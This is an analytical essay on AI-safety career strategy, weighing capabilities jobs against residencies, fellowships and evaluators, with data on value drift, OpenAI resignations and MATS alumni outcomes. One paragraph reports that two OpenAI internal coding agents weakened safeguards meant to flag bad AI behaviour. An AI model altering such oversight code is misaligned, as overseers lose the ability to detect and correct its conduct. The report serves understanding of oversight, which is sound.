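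Anthropic's residency would bring her closer to frontier work. Residents use frontier models and have a mentor and their own computing budget. They stay for six weeks, three months or six months, and Anthropic pays them at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. The residency shows that people can learn inside a company without doing capabilities work. She is unlikely to be senior enough for it, though, so the company's fellowship programme, which is meant for newer researchers, would suit her better.

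Most of the funded programmes listed in Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) say plainly that applicants need no doctorate and no publications in machine learning. But getting a place may be difficult because they accept applications only once or twice a year, for short periods, and many of the winter rounds had already closed by October 2026. An engineer who had to answer a job offer in December might have to wait months for the next round.

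Competition for places was a serious obstacle in the early days. In 2021, Redwood Research got about 500 applications for a machine learning bootcamp that had room for only 30 people, even after it added ten places. A self-taught web programmer complained under Jones's post that people kept calling AI an emergency while implying that only a top programmer who could live near San Francisco could help. Another engineer could work only part-time and from home because of a child. Someone suggested EleutherAI, which builds open-source models, reproduces papers and works on safety in public. There are many more programmes now, but most of those above still expect people to move to London, Cambridge or California.

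A job at an evaluator, an organisation that tests other people's models, can teach skills that a course can't. For example, METR has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the UK AI Security Institute studies the risks from advanced systems, advises policymakers and works with companies and other governments. Staff at evaluators can learn how to find out what a model is capable of, sometimes with information that isn't public. They won't learn how to train a model at the largest scale, and they need most of the engineering skill before they start.

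A doctorate is much slower, usually taking four to six years, so someone who started now would finish between about 2030 and 2032. 80,000 Hours still considers it an option because a student can do useful research along the way and leave early if AI arrives sooner than expected, and because nearly all research leads have a doctorate. A doctorate is probably the wrong choice for someone who wants to be an engineer on a safety team, because they would spend years practising how to set a research agenda, often with little supervision.

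Finally, she could work for a company that uses AI without trying to advance it. A good one would teach her software engineering, testing and how to keep a complicated product running while she changes it. Mowshowitz recommended this kind of job, and judging by Shah's remarks, it seems more useful now than when safety teams mainly wanted people to run experiments. She would learn much less about why models behave as they do, so she might need a research programme afterwards. A year in such a job followed by three months at LASR Labs would still be quicker than two years on a training team.

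### Do AI agents now supply the engineering skill?

All of this could be out of date if AI can do the engineering. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people wrote the company's code themselves until 2023, then began pasting in short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 agents could write and edit whole files on their own. Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that researchers' use of agents there, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about once a month.

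*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI's follow-up to its September report, measures how well the agents do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% when writing code for running and serving models.

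The last two figures matter most for the engineer. Agents are already good at watching a training run for problems, which is the sort of work a junior member of a training team might get. They usually fail at getting code into the system that serves a model, and that work is closer to what Shah's team finds hard. This evidence suggests that experience on a training team is losing value faster than the ability to change a live product safely.

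OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so some of the rise could come from people learning which ones suit an agent. The comparison between tasks has the same problem, since people may trust agents with only the easier kinds of monitoring. Also, noticing a problem in a run is easier than understanding it. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once.

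Agents have also replaced some of the help colleagues used to give. Several OpenAI teams held regular sessions where researchers could get help with broken experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Agents make it easier for a newcomer to get an experiment running, but she may have fewer chances to pick up the tacit knowledge Jones was looking for, because colleagues probably passed on much of it in conversations like these.

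AI agents can now also outperform people at safety research, at least where researchers can measure success. Chen and colleagues had AI agents search the literature, propose a method, train the model and try to improve its scores on safety tests. They gave 28 experienced researchers the same problem and up to eight hours each. The best AI methods did better than the researchers' methods, and starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas didn't help. Eight hours is a short time for a research problem, so the result might have been different if the researchers had had a month. But a beginner who hopes to contribute by tuning a training method against a known test will probably find that an agent does it better.

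frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, draws the line in about the same place. People can give an agent any task with a score that is easy to check, such as making a model resist attempts to trick it. They still have to decide which scores are worth raising, work out how a model might cause harm, and make sense of surprising results. Some questions are hard to score at all, for instance whether a safety method will go on working when models get smarter.

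Some evidence suggests that agents are weaker at this less defined work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* found that frontier agents still struggle with open-ended projects. Its authors call the findings tentative, want to test more cases and newer models, and acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on whether AI will rapidly improve itself. At OpenAI, researchers complained to interviewers about agents' poor research judgement and about "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. The engineer can't assume that judgement will stay scarce for long either.

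Engineering skill keeps some of its value because someone has to check what coding agents do. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. A safety researcher who can't read such a safeguard's code has to rely on another agent to check whether it still works. Seeing that a change is wrong probably takes nearly as much understanding as writing the code, though less speed.

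Shah's account of hiring predates most of these results, so his team may need fewer people to write code now than it did in December 2025. But he said the hard part was making sure that a change to Gemini didn't hurt anything else, and a company that produces changes faster has more of them to check.

Frontier companies now also offer researchers access to AI agents. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* gives a doctoral student $7,000 a year for computing and conference travel together, which would cover less than three days at that rate. The student may not need as many agents, and OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models. Still, an outsider now has a reason to choose a programme by its computing budget as well as its mentors. Inside a company, an engineer would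 get the same agents on the safety team as on the training team.

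## Do people who join to learn go on to do safety work?

An engineer who takes a capabilities job as training has to move to safety work afterwards, on the company's own safety team or elsewhere. Some people do move, but the cases people usually cite are individual careers, which can't show what share of those who planned to move did so. In the worked example, the engineer had a 50% chance of moving. If the chance were 10%, the expected benefit would be a fifth as large and the harm would be the same.

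### Why people might stay

Expert 4 in 80,000 Hours' survey described how value drift might happen. Someone who worries about AI goes to OpenAI or DeepMind to learn machine learning. They make friends with other AI researchers and come to admire the systems they build. Eventually they accept some reason for thinking the danger is overblown, although they never heard an argument that would have convinced them at the start. Expert 4 didn't have a particular person in mind, but wouldn't have been surprised to hear of one.

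Drift can look like learning. 80,000 Hours points out that colleagues may also change someone's mind with good arguments, and a frontier company is a good place to find out how models behave. The difference is whether the person would have accepted the argument before joining, which is hard to check afterwards because their views have already changed.

Expert 1 noticed that people at companies doing capabilities work tend to believe, or come to believe, that alignment will be fairly easy, and guessed that motivated reasoning and social pressure explain much of this. But the same pattern would appear even if nobody changed their mind, because optimists are more willing to join such companies and pessimists are more likely to leave.

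80,000 Hours doubts that many people will completely reverse their views, since the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks. But an engineer can stay on the training team without reversing her views if she believes her work there already helps.

Charlie Rogers-Smith, in his 2022 guide *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, thought it might be worth spending the first couple of years wherever a person would grow the most. But he feared that people would not then switch to the most valuable alignment work they could do, because it is easy to justify work that isn't helping. He said this could happen even at companies that claim to focus on safety.

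He nevertheless called Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research safe bets. For people who couldn't get into any of them, he thought the value of learning outside a safety team, for example at Google Brain, depended largely on whether they expected to be able to move to safety work later. Moving would take initiative, and they would have to keep forming their own views about alignment in the meantime.

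Leaving a frontier company is often expensive, because staff get part of their pay in shares and are rewarded for staying at least through the first few years. Suppose a company promises an engineer $1 million in shares, in equal parts over four years. If she leaves after two years, she gives up $500,000, or $1.5 million if the shares have tripled in value. She would normally keep receiving shares if she moved to the company's safety team, so this mainly discourages moves to nonprofits, universities or governments.

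Promotion can make both moves harder. After three years an engineer might be leading part of the training team, while a safety team might take her only as an ordinary member. The best engineers, whom safety teams would most like to hire, will have this problem soonest. Expert 1, who warned about people who keep getting promoted, suggested that an engineer in this position could ask for more safety projects within her existing role, and expected this to work a reasonable fraction of the time.

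Legal ties mostly restrict what people can say after they leave. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff risked losing their equity if they refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, and those who signed couldn't mention that it existed. Carlsmith writes that Anthropic also used to have such secret agreements, but has discontinued them and no longer enforces the old ones. An engineer who signed an agreement like this could still do safety research elsewhere, but she might not be able to publish a critical evaluation of her old employer's models.

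### Who has moved?

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, came to safety from finance. He told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that he first accepted the arguments about AI risk at about 14, and then did "absolutely nothing about this for a very long time". At university he interned at trading firms, including Jane Street, which offered him a job.

He changed his plans partly because he met some established researchers, who seemed sane and had respectable jobs, and he could see the point of their research. He met them after an advising call with 80,000 Hours, which had annoyed him because the adviser kept telling him to work on AI safety. He also realised that he could try safety work and stop if it was terrible, so he took a year out and did three safety internships. He didn't much enjoy any of them, but they convinced him that there was useful work he could do.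 Then Chris Olah offered him a place on Anthropic's interpretability team, and he loved the work.

Nanda never took a capabilities job to learn, so his case doesn't show that the plan works. But he agreed with the arguments for about seven years before he acted on them, and no one at a frontier company had weakened his concern. An engineer on a training team could stay as worried as when she joined and still never apply to a safety team. If his case is typical, meeting people on the safety team and trying a project with them would help her more than reading more arguments.

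General software engineers can switch too, as Anthropic's had by 2021. Google DeepMind has also been looking for them. Its AGI safety team has a small engineering group, run by Vikrant Varma, that speeds up other people's research. Nanda invited good engineers to email him about it, especially if they already worked at Google, and said they didn't need to know anything about research or machine learning. Someone who maintains an ordinary Google product could apply, which is one reason not to work on training Gemini first.

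The clearest example of someone moving from capabilities work to safety is John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI who had developed some of its main training methods. Fortune (2024) reported that he had left for Anthropic that year to focus more on safety. He left Anthropic in early 2025 and joined Thinking Machines Lab, a new AI company. His career is a poor guide to what a junior engineer can do, because almost any team in the field would have hired him.

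Moves away from safety are harder to identify, partly because people disagree about what counts as one. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, helped lead its work on controlling superintelligence, then left to found Safe Superintelligence, which aims to build superintelligence safely. Fortune described this as a move towards safe AI, but 80,000 Hours says many of its warnings would also apply to Sutskever's company if the company became an industry leader. The people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic also wanted to put safety first, and their company now builds some of the most capable models in the world.

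Nanda's own students who joined AI companies mostly learned safety research first, so their careers don't depend on switching to it later. He has supervised about 50 junior researchers, many of them through MATS, and by Wiblin's count seven were doing important work at frontier companies by September 2025. Several others had important government or regulatory jobs. One former MATS student, Arthur Conmy, runs a team at Google DeepMind that tries to get interpretability tools into the company's products.

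### The resignations at OpenAI

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. The company publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had at the time. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received that share.

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it within days. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo had already left that year, and OpenAI had reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking information (Fortune, 2024). Leike, who complained that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", went to Anthropic.

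The departures continued over the summer. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the staff who had worked on AI's long-term risks had left within several months. According to Tech.co's *Half of OpenAI’s Safety Team Quit as Concerns Over AGI Mount*, about 14 people had left and 16 remained. Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" rather than coordinating their departures.

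These resignations show that high pay and the threat of losing equity don't keep everyone from leaving. But most of these people had already been doing safety work, so their resignations are weak evidence of whether an engineer on a training team would ever move to safety. The fact that 16 others stayed isn't evidence of value drift, since some may have thought the company needed worried people even more than before.

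The resignations do show that the safety team an engineer hopes to join may not last. Suppose she had followed Rogers-Smith's advice in mid-2022, judged OpenAI a safe choice, and joined its training team, planning to switch to safety after two years. She would have been ready to switch just after the company dissolved its best-known safety team. She could still have applied to OpenAI's other safety teams or followed Leike to Anthropic, but switching would have taken more work than she expected. An engineer who plans to transfer within a company should check that she would also be willing to leave it.

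### What the stories leave out

People who moved to safety are much easier to find than people who meant to and didn't. 80,000 Hours interviewed Nanda because he leads a safety team. It would be less likely to invite an engineer who planned to spend two years on a training team and is still there after eight. She might not think of her career as a failed plan, especially if her views had changed.

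Some of the bias runs in the other direction. Newspapers report resignations from safety teams, but not transfers from training teams to safety teams. Some people who left OpenAI before May 2024 couldn't publicly explain why.

To find out how often the plan works, someone would have to ask people about their intentions when they start a capabilities job and check what they are doing several years later. Looking only at the past jobs of today's safety researchers would miss everyone who stayed in capabilities work. 80,000 Hours might be able to run such a survey for some of the people it advises one to one.

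### Joining with the risks in mind

Before Joe Carlsmith started at Anthropic, he wrote down his worries about working there. He thought people easily absorb the views around them, and that Anthropic might be an echo chamber. He felt lucky to have already published most of his core views on AI. He also wrote that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than he thought a typical person at the company was. He and his readers will at least be able to see if that gap closes.

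Carlsmith planned to keep in touch with people who hold a variety of views about AI. But he wouldn't promise that his opinions would never move closer to his new colleagues', because he saw no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions. Under the terms he negotiated, Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write about anything else as long as he makes clear that he isn't speaking for the company. If the job keeps him from writing as much as he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

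A reader asked why he would accept shares at all, since someone who helps decide whether a model is safe shouldn't stand to lose a lot of money by saying no. He agreed that the conflict was real but decided to take them for now, because he wanted money to give away, for his family and for more freedom in later career choices. He said he might give the shares up if his role or the situation changed. Another Anthropic employee thought that their friends, colleagues and stable, high-status job biased them far more than their shares did. Someone replied that people don't notice everything that influences them.

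In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Greg Colbourn called Carlsmith's post "a full justification for not working at Anthropic". He accused Carlsmith of straining to defend a choice he knew, deep down, was wrong, and said Carlsmith could do more good by working towards an international treaty. The philosopher Richard Chappell replied that Carlsmith simply disagreed with Colbourn about which arguments were stronger.

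Chappell's reading is more plausible, and nobody can check what Carlsmith knows deep down. Colbourn also quoted a better objection, from an automated review of the post that another reader had shared, that Carlsmith hadn't looked hard enough at how rationalisation might lead many worried researchers to similar reasons for joining. Even if each of them were honest and careful, as a group they could still be wrong in the direction that suits them.

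Carlsmith is in a much better position than the engineer in the opening case because he joined with long-held views and many readers. She would start with less settled views and a job that doesn't involve safety, and few people would notice if she changed her mind.

### Do the precautions work?

80,000 Hours advises anyone who takes a job at a frontier company to keep friends outside it, so that they don't talk only to people whose incomes depend on the company's success. It suggests that researchers and engineers might also spend some work time with a safety-focused research group. It also advises employees to notice if the company changes their role so that it no longer does what they wanted, to keep some money outside the company, and to keep asking themselves whether they could still leave.

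Expert 1 would be most excited by an alignment researcher who spends some time at AI companies and some elsewhere, for example at a nonprofit. Working elsewhere would do more than a few outside friendships, because the researcher would have new colleagues and a different employer to please, but it would also be harder to arrange.

Nanda's main advice is to have a plan, because he thinks people who join a company just because they care about safety could do much better. He says that keeping a very different perspective from the people around him is a bit hard and takes active effort. He thinks people who find this as hard as he does, or harder, probably shouldn't join a company with little interest in safety. An engineer might not know how hard she will find it until she has joined.

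80,000 Hours gives no evidence in its guide that the precautions work. Some seem likely to help with particular obstacles. For instance, an engineer who has saved a year's living costs could afford to leave for a research programme that pays much less. It is harder to tell whether outside friends prevent value drift. If people with worried friends did stay worried, the reason might be that very worried people choose such friends. These friends could also keep an engineer from giving up a wrong belief. 80,000 Hours partly allows for this problem by recommending contact with people who are trying hard to have accurate beliefs about the risks, and Carlsmith's plan to hear a variety of views may address it better.

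None of these precautions includes a deadline. Someone who only asks herself now and then whether she could leave might keep answering yes for ten years without leaving. Before she starts, the engineer could choose the month in which she will apply to safety teams, write down what would count as a good reason to delay, and give a copy to a friend outside the company. This precaution has no more evidence behind it than the others, but she would find out within about two years whether she was keeping to her plan.

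## Did people who cared about safety stay away from the AI companies?

Many people who worried about AI joined the companies anyway, especially the safety teams. It is much harder to tell whether the advice kept engineers out of jobs training frontier models. Few people who went through a safety training programme now hold such jobs, but this could have several causes besides the advice.

### Whose plans did 80,000 Hours change?

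80,000 Hours has tried for years to measure its own influence. In its review of 2018, it counted "plan changes", cases where people moved into careers it thought more useful at least partly because of its advice. Staff rated each change 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 by how much extra good they expected from it, after allowing for the chance that the person would have made the same move anyway. By December 2018 they had recorded one change rated 1,000, 20 rated 100, 133 rated 10 and 1,986 rated 1.

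In 2018, 80,000 Hours counted moves to leading AI companies among its successes. Its review describes three people as examples of its best results. One of them, Michael Page, had left a career in law and became a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI. Another, a law student named Cullen, planned to join OpenAI's policy researchers after graduating. Neither was an engineer. 80,000 Hours also mentioned that its job board had led to placements at DeepMind.

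This method would have missed most of the people the claim is about. An engineer who read a warning, turned down OpenAI and stayed with her old employer wouldn't have changed careers, so nobody would have recorded a plan change. 80,000 Hours started tracking cases where it had made someone's career worse or the person had done harm. It listed five, and thought there were probably many others it didn't know about.

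The career changes that 80,000 Hours did count are also uncertain, because people find it hard to say what they would have done without its advice. The organisation admits in *Our mistakes* that it was once "overly credulous about how easy it is to cause career changes". In its 2020 review, it reported 11 net new "top plan changes" and 188 "criteria-based" ones, far fewer than the hundreds of minor changes it used to record each year.

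80,000 Hours (2025) knew of 142 people who had found an opportunity through its job board in 2024, counting grants and volunteer projects as well as jobs, and thought its records might capture as few as a third of the real placements. Users clicked on vacancies 961,519 times that year, or about 6,800 times for each known placement. According to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for the end of 2025, staff then asked 91 organisations about the board and learned of around 181 more placements. The survey couldn't count people who saw a vacancy on the board, followed the link to the warning and decided not to apply, because employers wouldn't know about them.

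### What led people into the field

In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed a wider group about what had shaped their careers. The respondents were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and some were staff at AI companies. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), written by a member of the Coefficient Giving team that funds training and recruitment, describes the results. In 2023, respondents listed their four most important influences without being given options. Of 329 people, 25% named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, 11% named Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, 4% named LessWrong and 3% named the Effective Altruism Forum.

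These percentages are probably too high for the programmes that Coefficient Giving funds. Coefficient Giving found some respondents through those programmes, and people who know who is running the survey may think of the funder's projects first. It tries to correct for this when it uses the data. The answers also mostly reflect events between 2020 and 2022.

During that period, 80,000 Hours was still fairly permissive about capabilities jobs. One respondent in five named 80,000 Hours, which listed some of those jobs as training, while far fewer named the forums where Habryka and others told people to refuse them. Yudkowsky was a strong influence in the other direction, but a person can credit his writing with convincing them that AI is dangerous and still ignore MIRI's views about where to work.

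The survey therefore suggests that discouraging advice had less reach than permissive advice, at least until 2022. It doesn't show how much either affected a person's decision about a particular job offer. It was also unlikely to include someone who decided that all AI work was too harmful and took a job at a bank instead.

The same post includes the career stories of nine people whom its author picked because she thought they were doing valuable work. Two of them work on safety at frontier companies. A call with 80,000 Hours put one, Neel Nanda, in touch with people doing experiments at AI companies. The other, Gabriel Wu, discussed existential risk with other students at Harvard, attended a bootcamp, interned at Redwood Research and later applied to the companies. Several people eventually persuaded him to join OpenAI, where he now works on alignment. The author wanted to show how programmes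 bring people into the field, so her examples are unlikely to include anyone who was put off. But they do show that people in this community were steering some of its most promising members towards the companies.

### Where the trainees went

The training programmes have better records of where people ended up. In 2024, MATS surveyed everyone who had been through its first four programmes, the last of which took place in the summer of 2023, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of those, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or related safety work, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) was working on capabilities.

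MATS originally reported 7%, or five people. It later removed two who hadn't finished the programme in time to count and two who had replied late. Including the late replies, the figure is three out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS also published what the three said they were doing. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the main training run, and one did both alignment and pretraining there. The third was working on startups meant to improve AI safety, which many people wouldn't call capabilities work.

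About 85 alumni didn't reply, and people who had gone to build AI may well have been less willing to answer a safety programme's questions. If a tenth of those who didn't reply were in capabilities jobs, the true share of alumni in such jobs would be around 6%.

Someone else reviewed the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, and estimated that about 30 were at frontier companies but not on safety teams. In a comment on the Coefficient Giving post, someone from MATS gave a less favourable figure of eight alumni working in safety for every one working on capabilities, based on the programme's records of alumni careers over time.

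| Source of the figure | People covered | Share in capabilities jobs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 alumni | 1.4% | More than half of the alumni didn't reply |
| The same survey with two late replies | 74 alumni | 4.1% | Several other alumni also replied late and are still left out, so adding only these two skews it |
| Count of fellowship profiles | 647 people from nine fellowships | About 4.5% | Done quickly, partly with AI tools, and may include non-technical jobs |
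| MATS career records | Alumni employed in either safety or capabilities | About 11% | Leaves out everyone doing something else |

The last figure isn't directly comparable with the first. Among only the survey respondents employed in safety or capabilities, the ratio is about 35 to one, still far from eight to one. Later groups may have made different choices, or some people may have moved to capabilities after a few years in safety. Either way, at most about one in nine seems to have taken the kind of job the engineer in the opening case has been offered.

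We'd expect this low share whether or not the advice worked. MATS picks people who want to do safety research, finds them a mentor and makes them easier to hire, so most of them don't need to learn at a capabilities job first. The applicants it turns away are more like the engineer. In the summer of 2026, MATS had about 2,200 applications and made about 120 offers. The alumni figures leave out the other 2,080 or so, except those who got in another year or joined a different fellowship.

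### How many people work on technical safety?

The AI safety field has grown quickly, which suggests that people did not stay away from it altogether. Estimates put the number of people working full-time on technical safety at about 50 in 2020, fewer than 100 in 2021 and about 300 in 2022. By 2025 there were roughly 600, with another 500 in non-technical work such as policy.

The early numbers come from different people using different definitions, so the apparent tripling between 2021 and 2022 is probably not real. The 2025 estimate adds up the staff of 68 active technical organisations. Someone at one of these, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, said the count for their group was far too low and that many Chinese groups were missing, so the true total is probably higher.

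A field can double in size in three years and still lose the engineers it most needs. Nobody could tell from these totals or any of the surveys if thirty engineers had turned down jobs training frontier models over several years because of something they read. Detecting that would require counting engineers separately at each employer and recording where they had worked before.

### The complaint that too many people joined

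Other critics think this community did harm by sending the companies too many people. When Habryka told readers in 2022 not to take capabilities jobs, he added that effective altruists had already done great harm this way. A commenter on the Coefficient Giving post argued that efforts to get people working on existential risk had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those companies are counted among the results, the commenter thought, the efforts have probably done much more harm than good.

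The best evidence that safety-minded people joined AI companies is Anthropic, which a group of them founded in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. Andy Jones addressed his appeal for engineers that year to people who cared about AI safety. Another commenter on the post expects Anthropic donors to bring much more money into AI safety very soon, which suggests that people who care about safety did join the company.

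The 80,000 Hours job board is further evidence, since some of the AI company jobs on it looked to Remmelt like lobbying or engineering support. Niel Bowerman said in 2022 that he was keen for people to take capabilities roles as training. He became chief executive of 80,000 Hours in January 2024, seven months before it began advising against most such roles. In 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, staff noticed fewer safety-relevant vacancies at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind. But the number of listings depends on what the companies advertise and what the board accepts, so it is weak evidence of who applied.

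The Coefficient Giving post's author wasn't persuaded, arguing that anyone who blames the movement for the companies should also credit it for everyone now working on catastrophic risks. Without the movement, she thought, the world would have gained little time and would be facing the same dangers with less understanding of them. A third commenter agreed that the benefits should count as broadly as the costs, but still found it plausible that the overall effect was bad. This commenter's rough test for a recruitment programme was whether it puts people where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or helping others understand what is going on.

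MATS has said the risk that such programmes might train people who end up advancing capabilities is a real and important concern. A commenter defended the programmes with a made-up example in which there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 people to each group. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from ten to one to seven to one. But lowering the ratio is far too easy a standard to meet, because a programme that sent 900 people to capabilities and only 100 to safety would still lower it slightly, to 9.9 to one. The commenter from MATS thought one new safety researcher might make up for as many as 100 new capabilities researchers, though ten was also reasonable. Anyone who shares Soares's view that lost time can't be recovered would reject both numbers.

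A headcount also gives a company's founder the same weight as a junior programmer. If the movement did speed up AI a lot, it probably did so through a few founders and senior researchers, and the 1.4% or 11% of trainees who went into capabilities work mattered little by comparison.

Both complaints could therefore be right. The community could have helped create a frontier company and fill several safety teams while also discouraging junior engineers from joining companies where they would have learned to train large models. But Anthropic makes the second complaint somewhat less convincing. From 2021, an engineer worried about safety could get frontier experience at a company whose founders shared that worry, and at least two MATS alumni did. Engineers who joined Anthropic may still be there, which would help its safety work more than anyone else's.

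### People who turned a job down

A first-hand account would be more direct evidence than any of these figures. To support the claim, it would have to come from someone who, because of the advice, left an engineering job at a frontier company or passed up one they had been offered or could realistically have got. It would also have to show what the person did next, since they might have learned the same skills elsewhere.

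In its 2024 survey, MATS asked whether the programme had harmed anyone's career. A former machine learning engineer replied that they would plausibly have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, because the technical problems there were harder and work at MATS was faster and less deep. This is an example of someone giving up engineering skill to start safety research early, but the person didn't say that anyone had advised them to leave, or that the old job was at a frontier company.

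The 2022 LessWrong thread about which employers to avoid shows that some developers wanted this kind of advice, but it doesn't show which jobs they took afterwards.

Someone the companies rejected can also look like someone who stayed away. One person left a cybersecurity job in autumn 2022 and used a grant to spend a year learning alignment research. ChatGPT came out two months later, and many more people entered the field. Safety organisations that rejected this person usually said that 400 to 700 people had applied for the job. The person had also applied to the big AI companies and sometimes reached the final interview, but on paper they look like a capable programmer who chose independent study over an AI company.

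The same problem affects people who did join. A worried engineer on a training team might have followed 80,000 Hours' earlier advice to build career capital, or might have taken the job for the salary without reading that advice. So we can't measure the effect of the advice by counting worried people inside and outside the companies.

### A comparison that would isolate the effect

To measure the effect of the advice, we need to know what the same people would have done without it. Researchers could come closest in practice by finding engineers who are worried about AI and have an offer to work on capabilities at a frontier company, then comparing those who had come across discouraging advice with similar engineers who hadn't. They would have to ask the engineers about their worries and plans before they accepted or declined, because people tend to adjust their reasons afterwards. A few years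 later, the researchers could check where each engineer had worked and what they had learned.

Even then, the two groups might differ, because people who are already reluctant to join an AI company are more likely to look for reasons not to. Choosing at random who gets the advice would solve this. 80,000 Hours is well placed to try it because it can't talk to everyone who applies. In 2024, it received 9,444 applications for individual advice and held 1,317 calls. It could choose at random among borderline applicants, then follow up with both the people it advised and those it didn't.

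If 1,000 borderline applicants took part and 2% had an offer from a frontier company, each group would include only about ten such people, so chance could easily hide even a large effect. A call also covers much more than whether to work at an AI company, so the researchers would need to record what the adviser said about it.

Comparing people before and after 80,000 Hours rewrote its guide in August 2024 would provide more cases but a less reliable answer. 80,000 Hours changed its advice because of what had happened at OpenAI, and its readers had seen the same news, so any drop in applications that autumn might have had nothing to do with the new guide.

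The job board's links to the warning were missing for a few weeks in early 2024, which makes an easier test possible. 80,000 Hours could compare how often people clicked through to leading AI companies' vacancies before, during and after the gap, using jobs that never had a warning to account for ordinary changes in traffic. With more than 18,000 clicks in an average week across the whole board, there might be enough data to detect a modest effect. The test would cover only one mild warning, and it would measure clicks rather than how many people took jobs. But if clicks on the company jobs hardly changed, it would be harder to believe that the published advice kept many engineers out.

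## Did safety organisations lack engineering expertise, and was the advice to blame?

Safety organisations did lack technical expertise, but their greatest shortage was of people who had led research for years. From 2023 onwards, some could hire only a small share of the capable beginners available. Managers who described their hiring needs said little about experience of training frontier models, which an engineer would have missed by following the advice.

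### What critics found at Redwood and Conjecture

In 2023, anonymous critics writing as Omega published a series of critiques of well-known safety organisations. The first covered Redwood Research, the nonprofit that MIRI often pointed researchers and engineers to. Redwood had received about $14 million for its own work since 2021, and the critics thought its results underwhelming for the money.

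Their first criticism was that Redwood had few senior machine learning researchers. Its chief executive, Nate Thomas, had a PhD in physics. Its chief technology officer, Buck Shlegeris, had worked as a software engineer and then spent two years at MIRI. Its most experienced machine learning researcher had spent four years at OpenAI, which the critics considered about equal to the experience of a new PhD graduate.

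The critics didn't count four years at a frontier company as senior experience, though that is twice as long as the training job in the worked example. Redwood did have enough ordinary engineering skill. When it launched, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy called it "experienced and competent at software engineering", and the critics quoted her without disagreeing.

Their main example was a project on adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that make a model fail and then train it on them. Redwood wanted a system that never continued a text by having someone injured. The system fell well short of that goal, and even random samples contained failures. The critics called this unsurprising, because hundreds or even thousands of researchers had tried similar defences for almost a decade without success. They thought Redwood could have saved a lot of time and money by reading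 more of that work and talking to specialists.

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, replied that a critic can make any ambitious failure look obvious afterwards. He thought the project was about as ambitious as it should have been, but that Redwood was wrong to take on two hard goals at once instead of starting with the simplest case. A more experienced team might have seen that, so his reply supports the critics more than it first seems to. He rated Shlegeris above most people with machine learning PhDs overall, though below them at running experiments. Some of the critics changed their minds about Shlegeris.

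Other readers disagreed about which experience mattered. One respected four years at a top AI company notably more than a new PhD, and thought standard machine learning experience could teach bad research habits in interpretability. This reader still wanted Redwood to give standard machine learning experience more weight, especially for projects like adversarial training. Thomas agreed that Redwood had produced too little research, and largely blamed its management and how it was organised.

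The critics next examined Conjecture, a London startup that had raised about $10 million and grown from four people to at least 22 in little more than a year. They thought its research was poor, with unclear hypotheses and little testing, and partly blamed its leaders' inexperience. Its chief executive, Connor Leahy, had worked in machine learning for two years. Omega later explained that the complaint was about the team's lack of a senior technical expert, not about Leahy in particular. Conjecture called the critique a hit piece that focused on outdated strategies, but agreed that its research output had been weak.

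Leahy and another Conjecture founder had also helped found EleutherAI. In 2022 EleutherAI released a language model with 20 billion parameters, which it believed was the largest of its kind available to the public. Conjecture's leaders therefore knew more about training large models than most people outside the big companies. If the critics were right about Conjecture's research, its leaders had that knowledge but didn't know how to test a hypothesis.

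The critics advised against capabilities jobs at frontier companies. To build skills, they instead recommended a doctorate, a research assistant job, or machine learning engineering on an applied team at a major technology company, work they thought did little to advance capabilities.

### MIRI hired engineers for a different kind of work

MIRI (2017) planned to hire about ten research staff in two years, mostly software engineers. By the end of 2019 it had hired eight, and a ninth was due to start in February 2020. The early recruits included Edward Kmett, whom MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) describes as a noted developer in the programming language Haskell.

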